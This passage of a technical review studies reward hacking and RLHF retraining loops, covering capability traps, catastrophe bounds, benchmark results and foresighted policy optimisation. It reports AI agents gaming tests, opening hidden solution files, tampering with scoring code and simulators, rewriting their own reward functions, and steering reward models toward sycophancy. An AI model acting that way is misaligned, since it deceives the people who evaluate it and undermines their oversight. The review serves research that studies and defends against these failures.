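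The paper first conjectures that an agent puts effort into weakening its evaluation only once its capability, meaning the size of its effort budget, passes a threshold. The argument is that the first units of effort spent on the work itself are so productive that a small budget is best used there. As the budget grows, returns to further work diminish until weakening the evaluation yields more.

The second conjecture is that crossing the threshold can leave the designers worse off. A somewhat more capable agent might divert so much effort and weaken the evaluation so much that u falls. Wang and Huang call the range of capability where this happens a capability trap.

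The paper acknowledges that it proves neither conjecture. It assumes that greater capability never makes evaluation easier, on the grounds that capable agents produce more complex work. It also doesn't show that the net benefit of weakening the evaluation keeps rising with capability, which must hold for there to be a single threshold. The second conjecture requires both the first and a sharp enough transition.

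A more basic gap is that the agent gains nothing by weakening the evaluation under the original formula. Every measured quality adds to the agent's reward, so removing a check only lowers that reward. The agent needs some way to gain from a weaker evaluation, which the sketch assumes but doesn't derive.

One way to supply it is to keep the evaluation's total weight fixed. Suppose the agent with 5 tools can disable any of its 5 checks, that disabling each one takes c units of effort, and that λ and the production rule are as before. When the agent disables a check, that check's weight moves to the checks that remain. By disabling four, it can earn all the evaluation's reward from a single quality. This isn't worth the effort if the agent's budget is below 6c. Just above 6c, the agent disables four checks at once, and u drops to a third of its previous level. u doesn't return to that previous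 level until the budget reaches 22c.

Both conjectures are therefore true in at least one simple case, although the result depends on an evaluator that shifts its reward onto whatever it can still check. A human evaluator might instead become suspicious and withhold the reward. An evaluator that gave unclear work the benefit of the doubt would also create an incentive to weaken the evaluation.

Wang and Huang present their threshold as an economic account of the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that an AI system might cooperate while weak and defect once strong. They emphasise that only the agent's budget changes at the threshold, not its objective. But Bostrom's system cooperates because it expects people to stop it if it misbehaves too early. Wang and Huang's agent has no such expectation and gets more reward from other uses of its effort.

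### A limit set by information

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a related conclusion in a setting where the agent does not manipulate the evaluator. They treat capability as knowledge of the environment. Their agent knows exactly what each policy would lead to and picks the policy with the highest learned reward. They call the reward "consequentialist" because it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

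Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two baselines. One is the best policy that uses no information about the environment or the designers' wishes, much like a robot with an untrained neural network. Such a robot would probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The other is a fully informed agent that maximises a reward unrelated to what the designers want, such as a superintelligent robot that might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary objective. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold chosen between the two baselines.

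Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a learned reward must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × KL(threshold ‖ baseline)

The baseline is the average true reward from maximising an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. The KL term measures how far apart two coins are when one lands heads with probability equal to the threshold and the other with probability equal to the baseline. p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which an informed agent could bring about any one chosen outcome.

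The factor 1/p arises because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome has a one in 1,000 chance of being attainable, identifying one safe outcome is of little use. The learned reward has to identify about 1,000 safe outcomes so that the agent can probably reach at least one.

Marklund and colleagues think a realistic agent would need too much specification to be practical. Their example is a coding agent that runs software for an energy grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could rule out this behaviour once they thought of it, but the list of possible failures is too long to write down. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome in full might take terabytes, and that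 a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem itself can give much smaller numbers. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the KL term is only 2.3 bits. Even if p is one in a billion, the bound is a manageable 290 megabytes or so. The bound becomes enormous only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare or individual outcomes are astronomically hard to bring about. Both are plausible if an outcome is a complete record of everything that happens, but much less so if it is a broad condition such as "the power stayed on".

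This is why the theorem's assumption about generalisation matters so much. It treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about the others. A second theorem allows the designers to group outcomes with the same reward into classes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little if the agent can attain either all the outcomes in a class or none of them. But if an informed agent can almost always reach some outcome in a good class, p for that class is close to 1, and the lower bound shrinks to a few bits.

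They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information, however small, there is a reward containing that much information that can improve on the uninformed baseline if the optimisation is gentle enough. This holds provided the best uninformed policies aren't all equally good in practice. They control the optimisation with a KL penalty, so "gentle enough" means a large enough β, as it did for the toy summariser. The result shows that a suitable reward and penalty exist, but not how to find them.

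In both papers, a fixed evaluation can become inadequate as capability grows, but for different reasons. Wang and Huang's agent harms its designers by weakening the evaluation, and before the threshold, greater capability always raises u. Marklund and colleagues' agent finds harmful outcomes that the learned reward failed to exclude, without changing the evaluation.

### What experiments show

Wang and Huang propose testing the claim about tools directly by giving the same model progressively larger sets of tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation does not cover. The experiments described here vary other things, so they provide only indirect evidence about the claim.

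*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) comes closest because its visible tests checked features one at a time, while its hidden tests checked the same features in combination and so measured their interactions. Coding agents attempted 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. They passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was wider on larger tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program.

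The longest tasks needed nine times as much code as the shortest but had almost the same number of visible tests (an average of 54, against 53). The tests therefore probably covered a smaller share of the interactions between features as tasks grew, and performance on the interactions they missed fell too, as Wang and Huang would predict. But code length explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Larger programs are also harder to assemble correctly, so an agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap as one that gamed the tests. At least one agent clearly gamed them, by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs.

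In this experiment, more capable models, as measured by the general knowledge exam MMLU, tended to have smaller gaps, though even the strongest still had one. Extra rounds of refinement, which resemble a larger effort budget, didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on office-like tasks with a fixed set of tools. In one task, a model could filter a large log file in about eight steps, or take two steps to copy the answers from a metadata file not mentioned in the task. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

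Capability was a poor guide to these rates. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploitation was only about 0.26. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks (88.5%) with no recorded exploits, while OpenAI's o3 completed nearly as many (87.9%) with an exploit rate of 11.8%. Training seemed to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share a base model, but R1-Zero, whose further training relied on reinforcement learning, had an exploit rate of 13.9%, compared with V3's 0.6%. In Wang and Huang's terms, this looks more like a difference in λ than in capability, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

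Models exploited shortcuts more often when tasks were harder. When Thaman made the honest route longer without adding shortcuts, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, for example from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) made Wordle and two other puzzles harder and found the same tendency in most combinations of model and game.

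Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, confirmed it with newer models on 89 coding tasks. They left the reference solution and tests in a folder the agent could access. Even with a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol opened those files on 15.9% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 59.8%. On average, the models opened them more often on tasks that took longer.

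These findings don't fit well with the capability threshold. In Wang and Huang's theory, an agent starts to manipulate when it has plenty of effort to spare, but real agents exploit more when the honest work is demanding. Manipulation takes effort in the theory, whereas copying an answer from an exposed file saves it. A more capable model might therefore cheat less on a given task but still cheat as much overall if people give it harder tasks.

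There is some evidence that hacking can require a certain level of ability. In one training environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) recorded a hacking rate of 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 45–50% for base models with 7 to 8 billion. The larger models were also better at predicting what the evaluator would accept. But the evaluator was fixed, so these results don't show that capable models turn to weakening their evaluations.

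Direct tampering, meaning changes to the code or settings that determine the score, was among the main exploits of o1, o3, o4-mini and R1-Zero in Thaman's tests. Roth and colleagues cite reports of frontier models breaking out of the intended limits of their evaluations by exploiting previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which models trained on increasingly easy-to-game tasks later rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in less than 1% of test runs, but further training against it didn't eliminate it. The review cautions that the training was artificial and that such behaviour may not arise naturally.

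It is difficult to measure whether distortion grows with capability because different tests rank the same models differently. Among four models that Roth and colleagues compared, GLM-5.2 opened the forbidden files most often but cheated least on a benchmark of impossible tasks. Each model cheated on at least 78% of the tasks in that benchmark and at most 2% in another.

Better evaluation can also take less work than Proposition 2 suggests. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring code and verified intermediate steps, which cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with no significant loss of task success. One barrier around the scoring code blocks many exploits at once, so developers don't need a separate check for every pair of tools. But such a barrier doesn't improve qualities that the score omits.

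## Retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs

Protecting the scoring code stops an agent from tampering with its score, but it doesn't correct errors in the score. To fix those, developers can refit the reward model on new comparisons of the policy's outputs, reoptimise the policy and repeat. Whether this loop settles depends partly on how strongly the policy's outputs respond to each refit.

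### Performative stability

A bank that expects a loan applicant to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call such predictions "performative" because they influence the outcome they predict. A model is performatively stable if, among the available models, it has the lowest expected loss on the data its deployment produces. Refitting a stable model on that data gives the same model.

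When performative prediction is applied to RLHF, the model is the reward model, and the data are the labelled outputs of the policy optimised against it. A performatively stable reward model and its policy form a retraining fixed point. Because the loss measures how badly the reward model predicts the labellers' choices, stability means that the reward model predicts those choices as well as it can on the policy's current outputs. It doesn't guarantee that the policy does well by u.

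Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which there is exactly one stable model and repeated refitting reaches it. It uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit.
- The smoothness L limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature the loss has anywhere.

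The condition is

ε < γ / L

Suppose two models differ by one unit. Their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most εL. If the loss has curvature of at least γ, the two refitted models differ by at most εL/γ. When this ratio is below 1, every refit brings the models closer together, and repeated refitting converges to a stable model from any starting point. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable model by a factor of about 1,000.

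Perdomo and colleagues also show that dropping any one of the assumptions allows cases where refitting never converges. In one case, the parameter lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is a straight line whose slope is a small positive multiple of the deployed parameter. The value 0 is stable, but refitting after any positive value gives −1 and after any negative value gives 1, so the model alternates between the two forever. This happens however weakly the data respond, because the loss has no curvature.

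A stable model can therefore exist even if repeated refitting never reaches it, and proving existence takes much weaker assumptions than proving convergence. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the parameters are confined to a closed and bounded range, and the sensitivity is finite, however large. The standard tool for such results is Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It covers rules that assign each model a whole set of equally good refits, provided each set is convex and the sets don't jump as the model changes. With one parameter and a single best refit, a stable model exists because a continuous curve that maps a closed interval into itself has to meet the diagonal, where input and output are equal. The theorem doesn't determine how repeated refitting behaves near that point.

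If the data do jump, there may be no stable model. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least one half and 1 if it predicts less. Every prediction is wrong once deployed, and refitting alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0.

### Why RLHF breaks the condition

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* applies this theorem to RLHF and concludes that the sensitivity condition generally fails. A small change in the reward model can greatly change the optimal policy, and therefore the data for the next refit.

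The exponential tilt determines how sensitive the policy is to the scores. If the policy chooses between two answers and writes the first with probability p, then p rises at a rate of p(1 − p)/β as the first answer's lead in score grows. This rate is at most 1/(4β), which is 0.25 at β = 1, 1.25 at β = 0.2, and 2,500 at β = 0.0001, the value used in the paper's own experiments. At the optimum for that last β, raising one answer's score by 0.001 relative to the other's multiplies its odds by about 22,000. The sensitivity is finite whenever β is above zero, but it can be far too large for the theorem to apply.

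The curvature condition is also doubtful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss flattens as the gap in score grows, so its curvature has no positive lower bound unless the developers bound the scores or add a penalty on the parameters. Gauthier and colleagues checked the curvature of a small neural reward model's loss at 81 points during training and found that the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at each point.

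The loop can be stable even when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The main such case is a reward model flexible enough to score every output separately. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, notes that deployment can then change how often each kind of input appears without changing the best fit, as long as every kind still appears. If the labellers' verdict on a given output doesn't depend on the policy, one refit with enough data gives the right scores for those verdicts, and later refits change nothing. Instability must therefore come from limited capacity, outputs the policy has almost stopped writing, or labellers whose judgements shift.

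Limited capacity in the reward model can by itself destabilise the toy summariser. Suppose the reward model can detect only length, which is 0 for the muddled summary, 1 for the concise one and 2 for the padded one. In each round, labellers rate the current policy's summaries at their true value, u. The developers then fit a straight line to the ratings as a function of length and reoptimise the policy from the original reference at β = 0.2.

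| Round | Reward per unit of length | What the new policy writes | Average u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Mostly muddled and concise | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 98% padded | 0.52 |
| 2 | −1.49 | Almost all muddled | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | Almost all padded | 0.50 |
| 4 | −1.50 | Almost all muddled | 0.00 |

When the summaries in the data are short, longer ones are better, so the reward model learns to reward length and the policy pads its summaries. The next reward model is trained on these long summaries, where extra length lowers quality, so it penalises length and the policy's summaries become muddled. Each reward model is accurate about the summaries in its own data, but the policy never settles on concise summaries.

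Retraining has a fixed point. With a reward of about 0.23 per unit of length, the policy writes the concise summary 59% of the time, average u is 1.28, and refitting gives 0.23 again. But near that point each refit multiplies any deviation by about −5, so retraining moves the reward away from it. With β = 2 the policy responds less strongly to the reward, and retraining settles within about five rounds at an average u of 1.11. Here the KL penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward and also determines whether retraining converges.

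### A model with one reward weight

Instability can also arise because a feature becomes less informative once the policy is rewarded for it, and the next example isolates this source. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik have used a similar model to study data that people can manipulate.

Suppose outputs vary in quality, with variance 1, and independently in how easily the policy can game them, with variance k. The reward model sees only a feature x, such as how thorough an answer looks:

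x = quality + b × gaming

Here b is the weight the reward model gives to x. The more it rewards apparent thoroughness, the more of that appearance comes from gaming. The developers refit by finding the weight that best predicts quality from x, which is the covariance of quality and x divided by the variance of x:

new b = 1 / (1 + k × b²)

With k = 1 and a starting weight of 1, the weight falls to 0.5, rises to 0.8, falls to 0.61 and eventually settles at 0.682. The reward model is then calibrated, meaning that outputs with a given x have exactly the average quality the score predicts. But 32% of the variation in x is gaming, and further refitting will not remove it.

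Each k has exactly one fixed point, because the right-hand side falls as b rises. Near the fixed point, each refit multiplies a small deviation by −2(1 − b), so the deviation shrinks only if b is above one half, which happens when k is below 4.

| k | Fixed point | Deviation multiplied by | Result of full refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | −0.64 | Settles |
| 2 | 0.590 | −0.82 | Settles, more slowly |
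| 8 | 0.418 | −1.16 | Alternates between 0.854 and 0.146 |
| 16 | 0.345 | −1.31 | Alternates between 0.933 and 0.067 |

At k = 8, a weight of 0.854 rewards gaming so strongly that x becomes a poor indicator of quality, and the refit cuts the weight to 0.146. Gaming then almost stops, x becomes informative again, and the next refit restores the weight to 0.854. In general, the two weights in the cycle add up to 1 and multiply to 1/k, so they can differ only if k is above 4.

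A test like Perdomo and colleagues' guarantees convergence only if every refit brings any two weights closer together. Here that condition holds only for k below about 2.37, but the loop also converges for k between that value and 4.

Changing the refitting procedure can let the weight reach the fixed point without moving that point. If the developers move the weight only halfway towards its refitted value each round, then at k = 8 it goes from 1 to 0.56, then 0.42, then 0.417, which is close to the fixed point.

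Refitting on the data from all rounds together has a similar effect. The new weight depends on the average of b² over every past round, which changes less and less as rounds accumulate, so this version converges for any k, though more slowly. At k = 8, starting from a weight of 1, the first refit overshoots to 0.11, and the weight has risen only to 0.40 after ten refits. The fixed point is the same in every version, so keeping old data stops the cycling without removing the gaming.

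### Four rounds of RLHF

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested the loop on language models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward model in the main experiments had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model picked the better one, and the researchers refitted the reward model. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

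After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the reference. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the reference stayed above zero even at large distances. The learned and gold rewards moved closer with each round. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every configuration. Refitting also helped in Reddy M and Karmakar's programming experiment.

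The levelling off is to be expected near a fixed point. But the researchers measured how closely the reward model agreed with the gold model, not whether refitting still changed the reward model, and four rounds are too few to rule out a slow cycle.

They tested three ways of using the comparisons from earlier rounds: training the reward model on only the latest 1,000, on a sample of 1,000 spread over all rounds, or on everything collected so far. Using everything worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Most of this advantage may have come from the amount of data, because by the fourth round the reward model was training on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. That difference alone could matter a great deal, given the minimum of about 2,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The mixed sample is a fairer test of the stabilising effect that old data has in the one-weight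 model, because its size stayed constant, and it did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone.

Combining the reward models from different rounds took less compute than retraining on all the data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or their parameters did no better than using the latest model. With 160-million-parameter models, by the fourth round, averaging the scores did almost as well as pooling all the data, and so did optimising the lowest score that any of the models gave.

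Restarting the policy from the reference in every round was the most reliable choice. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly didn't recover.

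The exponential tilt suggests one reason. A policy that continues from the last round may also have its KL penalty measured from there, an option that Gauthier and colleagues mention for practical algorithms. If it does, and the scores stay the same, every round multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β) again. After n rounds the policy is

original reference × exp(n × r/β), rescaled

This is the policy that a single round would produce with β divided by n. For the original toy summariser, five rounds at β = 1 give the β = 0.2 column of the first section's table, where 94% of summaries are padded. A penalty that looks moderate in each round therefore does not limit how far the policy moves in total. Unless refitting changes the scores, the policy collapses onto the highest-scoring output, and it stops changing only when everything it writes has the same score. The policy would lose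 all its variety even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

The KL penalty in the experiments subtracted only 0.02 points of reward at a distance of 200 nats, so the accumulated training steps probably mattered more than the moving reference. The paper attributes the failure in the later rounds to falling entropy, meaning the policy's outputs had become too uniform for further training to improve them.

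If each round continues training from the last policy, the loop also falls outside Perdomo and colleagues' framework, in which the deployed model alone determines the data. Two runs with identical reward models can produce different outputs if their policies have different histories. Even a perfect new reward model might not undo behaviour the policy learned from an earlier one.

### An accurate reward model with a poor policy

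*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* suggests that a performatively stable reward model would not be overoptimised, because it remains the best fit to the outputs of the policy trained against it. Gauthier and colleagues' Proposition D.10 is a counterexample.

Their policy produces a single output y, which is a point in space. The reward model is linear, so it gives y a score of w · y, where w is a vector of weights. Moving away from the origin costs the policy (β/2) × ‖y‖², which plays the part of the KL penalty. The best output for the current weights is therefore

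y = w / β

The developers then observe the true value of that output, y, and adjust w by a small gradient step to reduce the squared error in the output's score. The adjustment is a multiple of y, which already points in the same direction as w, so retraining can change the length of w but not its direction. If the initial direction is slightly wrong, it stays wrong, because the policy never produces an output in any other direction that could reveal the mistake.

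To put numbers on this, suppose the ideal output is worth 10, and value falls with distance from it according to 10 × exp(−0.2 × distance²). The line along which the policy moves passes within 1 unit of the ideal output, and its closest point is 2 units from the origin. Let β = 0.5, with no weight decay. At a distance z along the line,

true value = 10 × exp(−0.2 × [1 + (z − 2)²])

score = 0.5 × z²

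The policy stops moving when the two are equal.

| Distance along the line | True value | Score from the current reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 8.19 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 6.70 | 4.50 |
| 3.36 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

At a distance of 2, the policy has reached the best output on its line. But the reward model gives that output a score of 2.00 when it is worth 8.19, so the developers increase the weights, which pushes the policy further out. This continues until the policy reaches a distance of 3.36, where the score equals the output's true value of 5.65 and retraining stops. A policy trained on u with the same penalty would produce an output worth 9.87.

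The final reward model scores the policy's own output correctly, but it gives a score of 3.36 to both the best output on the line, which is worth 8.19, and the ideal output, which is worth 10. Accuracy on the policy's outputs therefore can't establish that the policy is aligned. A useful test has to include outputs the policy doesn't currently produce, such as answers from the reference policy or from human experts.

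Gauthier and colleagues call the general problem "alignment collapse". In their account, the policy exploits outputs that the reward model overrates. By the time retraining corrects one such error, the policy has moved to another poorly covered region. In Proposition D.10, by contrast, the reward model underrates every output the policy produces before the last one. The policy overshoots because the developers correct those underestimates, and a linear reward model that assigns a high reward to an output at a distance of 2 must assign an even higher one at a distance of 3.

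The result also depends on the updates being small. In this example, the proposition's assumptions hold for learning rates below about 0.023. Above about 0.046, the fixed point still exists, but retraining no longer settles there because each update overshoots it and ends up farther away than before, as in the one-weight model at k = 8.

The setting is deliberately extreme: the reward model can't represent the true objective, and the policy produces only one output per round. Gauthier and colleagues tested how much this matters by training small neural reward models over 4,000 rounds in a 10-dimensional version of the problem. When the reward model had two hidden layers of 32 units, the policy ended far from the ideal output. With two layers of 256 units, this gap largely disappeared.

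Keeping all the data also helped. The reward model received five new outputs per round, about 20,000 by the end, and keeping them all brought even the small network's policy close to the ideal. Increasing the reward model's memory from the latest output to the latest 500 didn't reliably prevent the failure. A memory of 500 covers only the last 100 rounds, and the policy may have stopped producing the outputs that would correct the reward model before then, whereas the full history still includes them.

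These remedies work when extra capacity or data can capture what the labellers want. They can't help if the labellers themselves prefer padded summaries.

### When judgements respond to the reward

So far we have assumed that labellers judge an output the same way whichever reward model is in use. Hardt studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a video platform promotes the videos it expects people to watch for longest, and the promotion increases their watch time. Something similar could happen in RLHF if labellers got used to the style the reward model favours and began to prefer it.

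Hardt divides the average outcome into a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality, and a part proportional to the current prediction. If s is the first part and c the strength of the feedback, refitting gives

new prediction = (s + c × current prediction) / (1 + penalty)

The penalty discourages large predictions and is separate from the KL penalty on the policy. Refitting converges from any starting point if and only if the absolute value of c is less than 1 + penalty.

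This example uses a video with s = 3, a starting prediction of 0 and, at first, no penalty. If c = 0.5, the predictions are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and they converge to 6, twice the video's quality. If c = 1, every refit adds another 3, and no stable prediction exists. If c = 1.5, a fixed point exists at −6, but the predictions move away from it, through 3, 7.5 and 14.25. Adding a penalty of 1 when c = 1.5 makes the predictions converge to 6.

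Hardt emphasises that a suitable penalty makes retraining converge however strong positive feedback is, and that the result is proportional to s. If the feedback is the same for all outputs, the stable predictions are too large but still rank the outputs correctly. Hardt's extension to varying feedback shows that the predictions may rank outputs wrongly when feedback differs between them. Suppose two answers are equally good, with s = 3, but labellers' liking for a confident style grows with exposure (c = 0.5) while their liking for a cautious style doesn't (c = 0). With no penalty, the stable scores are 6 for the confident answer and 3 for the cautious one. A policy trained on these scores would favour the confident style, and new ratings would keep matching the scores.

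Developers could in principle detect this from three successive reward models. Hardt shows that the change in a prediction from one refit to the next, divided by the previous change, equals c / (1 + penalty). In the first video example, the prediction rises by 3 and then by 1.5, so c is 0.5. Subtracting half the earlier prediction from the later one gives the underlying quality, 4.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 3. When feedback varies between outputs, the same calculation works for each output separately. The loop need not have converged, but s and c must stay constant over the three rounds. If labellers' standards change for unrelated reasons, the ratio no longer measures the feedback.

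## When one side anticipates the other

At a retraining fixed point, neither side accounts for how the other will respond. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader accounts for the follower's response, and either the policy or the designers can lead.

If the follower has a single best response, a leader does at least as well by its own objective as it would at a retraining fixed point, because it can always make its fixed-point move and get the same response. Whether the designers benefit depends on the leader's objective. Designers who lead try to raise u, or their best measure of it, but a policy that leads is optimised to raise the learned reward, which helps the designers only if they can trust the refitted scores.

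### The steering term

Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's parameters, and J(θ, φ) the expected learned reward minus the KL penalty. When θ changes, the developers refit the reward model to the new outputs, and φ*(θ) is the best fit. If training takes the refit into account, the slope of J with respect to θ is

∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which holds the scores fixed. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, multiplies the effect of the policy's outputs on the refitted reward model by the effect of the reward model's change on the policy's score. Standard iterative RLHF leaves out this second term.

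The remaining unknown is dφ*/dθ. At the best fit, the slope of the reward model's loss L with respect to φ is zero, and it must be zero again after the policy changes and the developers refit. This gives

dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ∂θ) / (∂²L/∂φ²)

The numerator measures how much the new outputs change the slope of the loss, and the denominator is the curvature of the loss. The smaller the curvature, the further a given change in the data moves the reward model. With many parameters, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

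The crucial assumption is that L is strongly convex in φ, so that there is a single best fit that moves smoothly as the policy changes. Neural reward models violate this assumption, as the curvature measurements in the previous section showed. The derivation also assumes smooth functions, a bounded space of outputs, a policy that gives every output nonzero probability, and enough training between policy updates for the reward model to get close to its best fit.

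Gauthier and colleagues prove that steering is equivalent to adding a bonus to each output's score. They call the total the effective reward. The bonus for output y is the rate at which the policy's average score rises when y gets more weight in the refitting data. If the reward model minimises squared error against ratings equal to u, the bonus is

−[r(y) − u(y)] × s(y)

where s(y) measures how strongly a correction to y's score carries over to the policy's average score. When s(y) is positive, overrated outputs lose reward and underrated outputs gain it.

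In one important case s(y) is exactly 1. Suppose the reward model includes a constant that the developers can adjust freely. After every refit, the average of r over the policy's outputs must equal the average of u, because otherwise shifting the constant would improve the fit. A policy that maximises its refitted score minus the penalty is therefore maximising

average u − β × KL

The effective reward is then u itself, even if the reward model is too simple to represent u. The length-only reward model from the previous section is an example. The table shows its scores after the developers fit it to the reference policy's summaries.

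| Summary | Refitted score | Steering bonus | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0 |
| Concise | 1.50 | +0.50 | 2 |
| Padded | 2.77 | −2.27 | 0.5 |

Without foresight, the retraining loop at β = 0.2 alternated between padded and muddled summaries. A policy that accounted for the reward model's refitting would write the concise summary more than 99.9% of the time.

Without foresight, the refitted reward model wouldn't keep the policy there. It would give about 0.08 points per unit of length, and a policy optimised against those scores alone would write the concise summary only 52% of the time. The steering term therefore has to stay in every round of training.

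With foresight, the policy in Proposition D.10 could also leave its line and move to the output worth 9.87. But the exact result applies to ratings, because comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant. If the reward model recovers the differences in score correctly and the developers fix the score of some reference output, the policy again maximises average u minus the penalty. This is not guaranteed if the reward model is too simple to recover those differences.

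### Foresighted policy optimisation

Gauthier and colleagues add the missing term to the policy's reward and call the method foresighted policy optimisation (FPO). Inverting the Hessian of a large reward model is impractical, so their "relaxed" version ignores curvature and considers only how training on an output would change that output's own score. For squared error, the corrected reward is

r(y) − h(y) × [r(y) − u(y)]

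where h(y) is positive and depends on the chosen strength of the correction and on how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters.

This formula contains u, so the relaxed version gives the policy direct information about the true objective. When h(y) is 1, the corrected reward is exactly u. In a test with a linear reward model, outputs had 50 dimensions, only three of which affected u. The standard policy drifted into the other 47, while the corrected one came close to the ideal output. But h(y) at the ideal output was 1.2, so the policy's reward there was 1.2u − 0.2r.

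The same caution applies to the neural-network simulation, which used the 10-dimensional setting described in the previous section. Across five random seeds, the standard policy improved at first and then drifted away from the ideal output, while the corrected policy converged to it. Leaving out curvature seemed to matter little. Along one training run, the policy gradient from the relaxed correction had an average cosine similarity of 0.956 with the gradient from a version that included curvature. These tests confirm that the correction points the right way when u is known, but developers use a reward model because they can't compute u for every output.

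A second version, "lookahead" FPO, doesn't require u. One training step on an output changes its score roughly in proportion to the relaxed correction, so the developers can estimate the correction by comparing the last two versions of the reward model. If the latest update lowered an output's score, the method treats the output as still overrated and penalises it further.

Gauthier and colleagues tried both versions on Llama-3.2-1B. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight answers of at most 32 tokens to a prompt. The standard method selected the answer with the highest learned reward, and FPO selected the one with the highest corrected reward. The policy then trained on the selected answer, and the reward model trained on a comparison between that answer and a reference answer. Afterwards, a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the resulting policies' answers to the 817 questions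 of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, excluding ties | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO vs standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| Lookahead FPO vs standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| Relaxed FPO vs lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% | 63.1% |

The lookahead result matters more to developers because they can't observe u, but the evidence for it is weak. Nearly half of the comparisons were ties. The reported p-value of 0.029 is for a one-sided test, and the two-sided value would be about 0.057. All the policies were trained with a single random seed, so the test doesn't account for variation between training runs.

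More encouragingly, the lookahead estimate had the same sign as the reward model's true error for 92.7% of the candidate answers it misjudged. The method can therefore detect overrated answers without access to u, at least in this run. All three policies scored about the same on general knowledge tests.

It is less clear what the policies were learning. The stand-in for human preference was a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B, and whichever answer was more predictable to that model counted as preferred. Predictability doesn't measure truthfulness. Since the policy started from the same model, the correction may have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point. The published comparisons don't include the original Llama model, so they don't show whether FPO made it more truthful or only limited the damage from training.

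The judge's instructions to penalise confident false statements may also have favoured caution. In one published example, the policy trained with relaxed FPO declined to say whether common vaccines permanently modify DNA, while the standard policy correctly answered that none do. Gauthier and colleagues ran the experiment on a laptop and trained only the reward model's final layer, and they describe it as a proof of concept.

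### When the policy gains from errors

A policy that can predict the next refit might also corrupt it. Gauthier and colleagues argue that an optimal policy with foresight is self-correcting, but they also write that an output earns a bonus when it pushes the reward model "toward overestimating" its reward. They describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into such errors.

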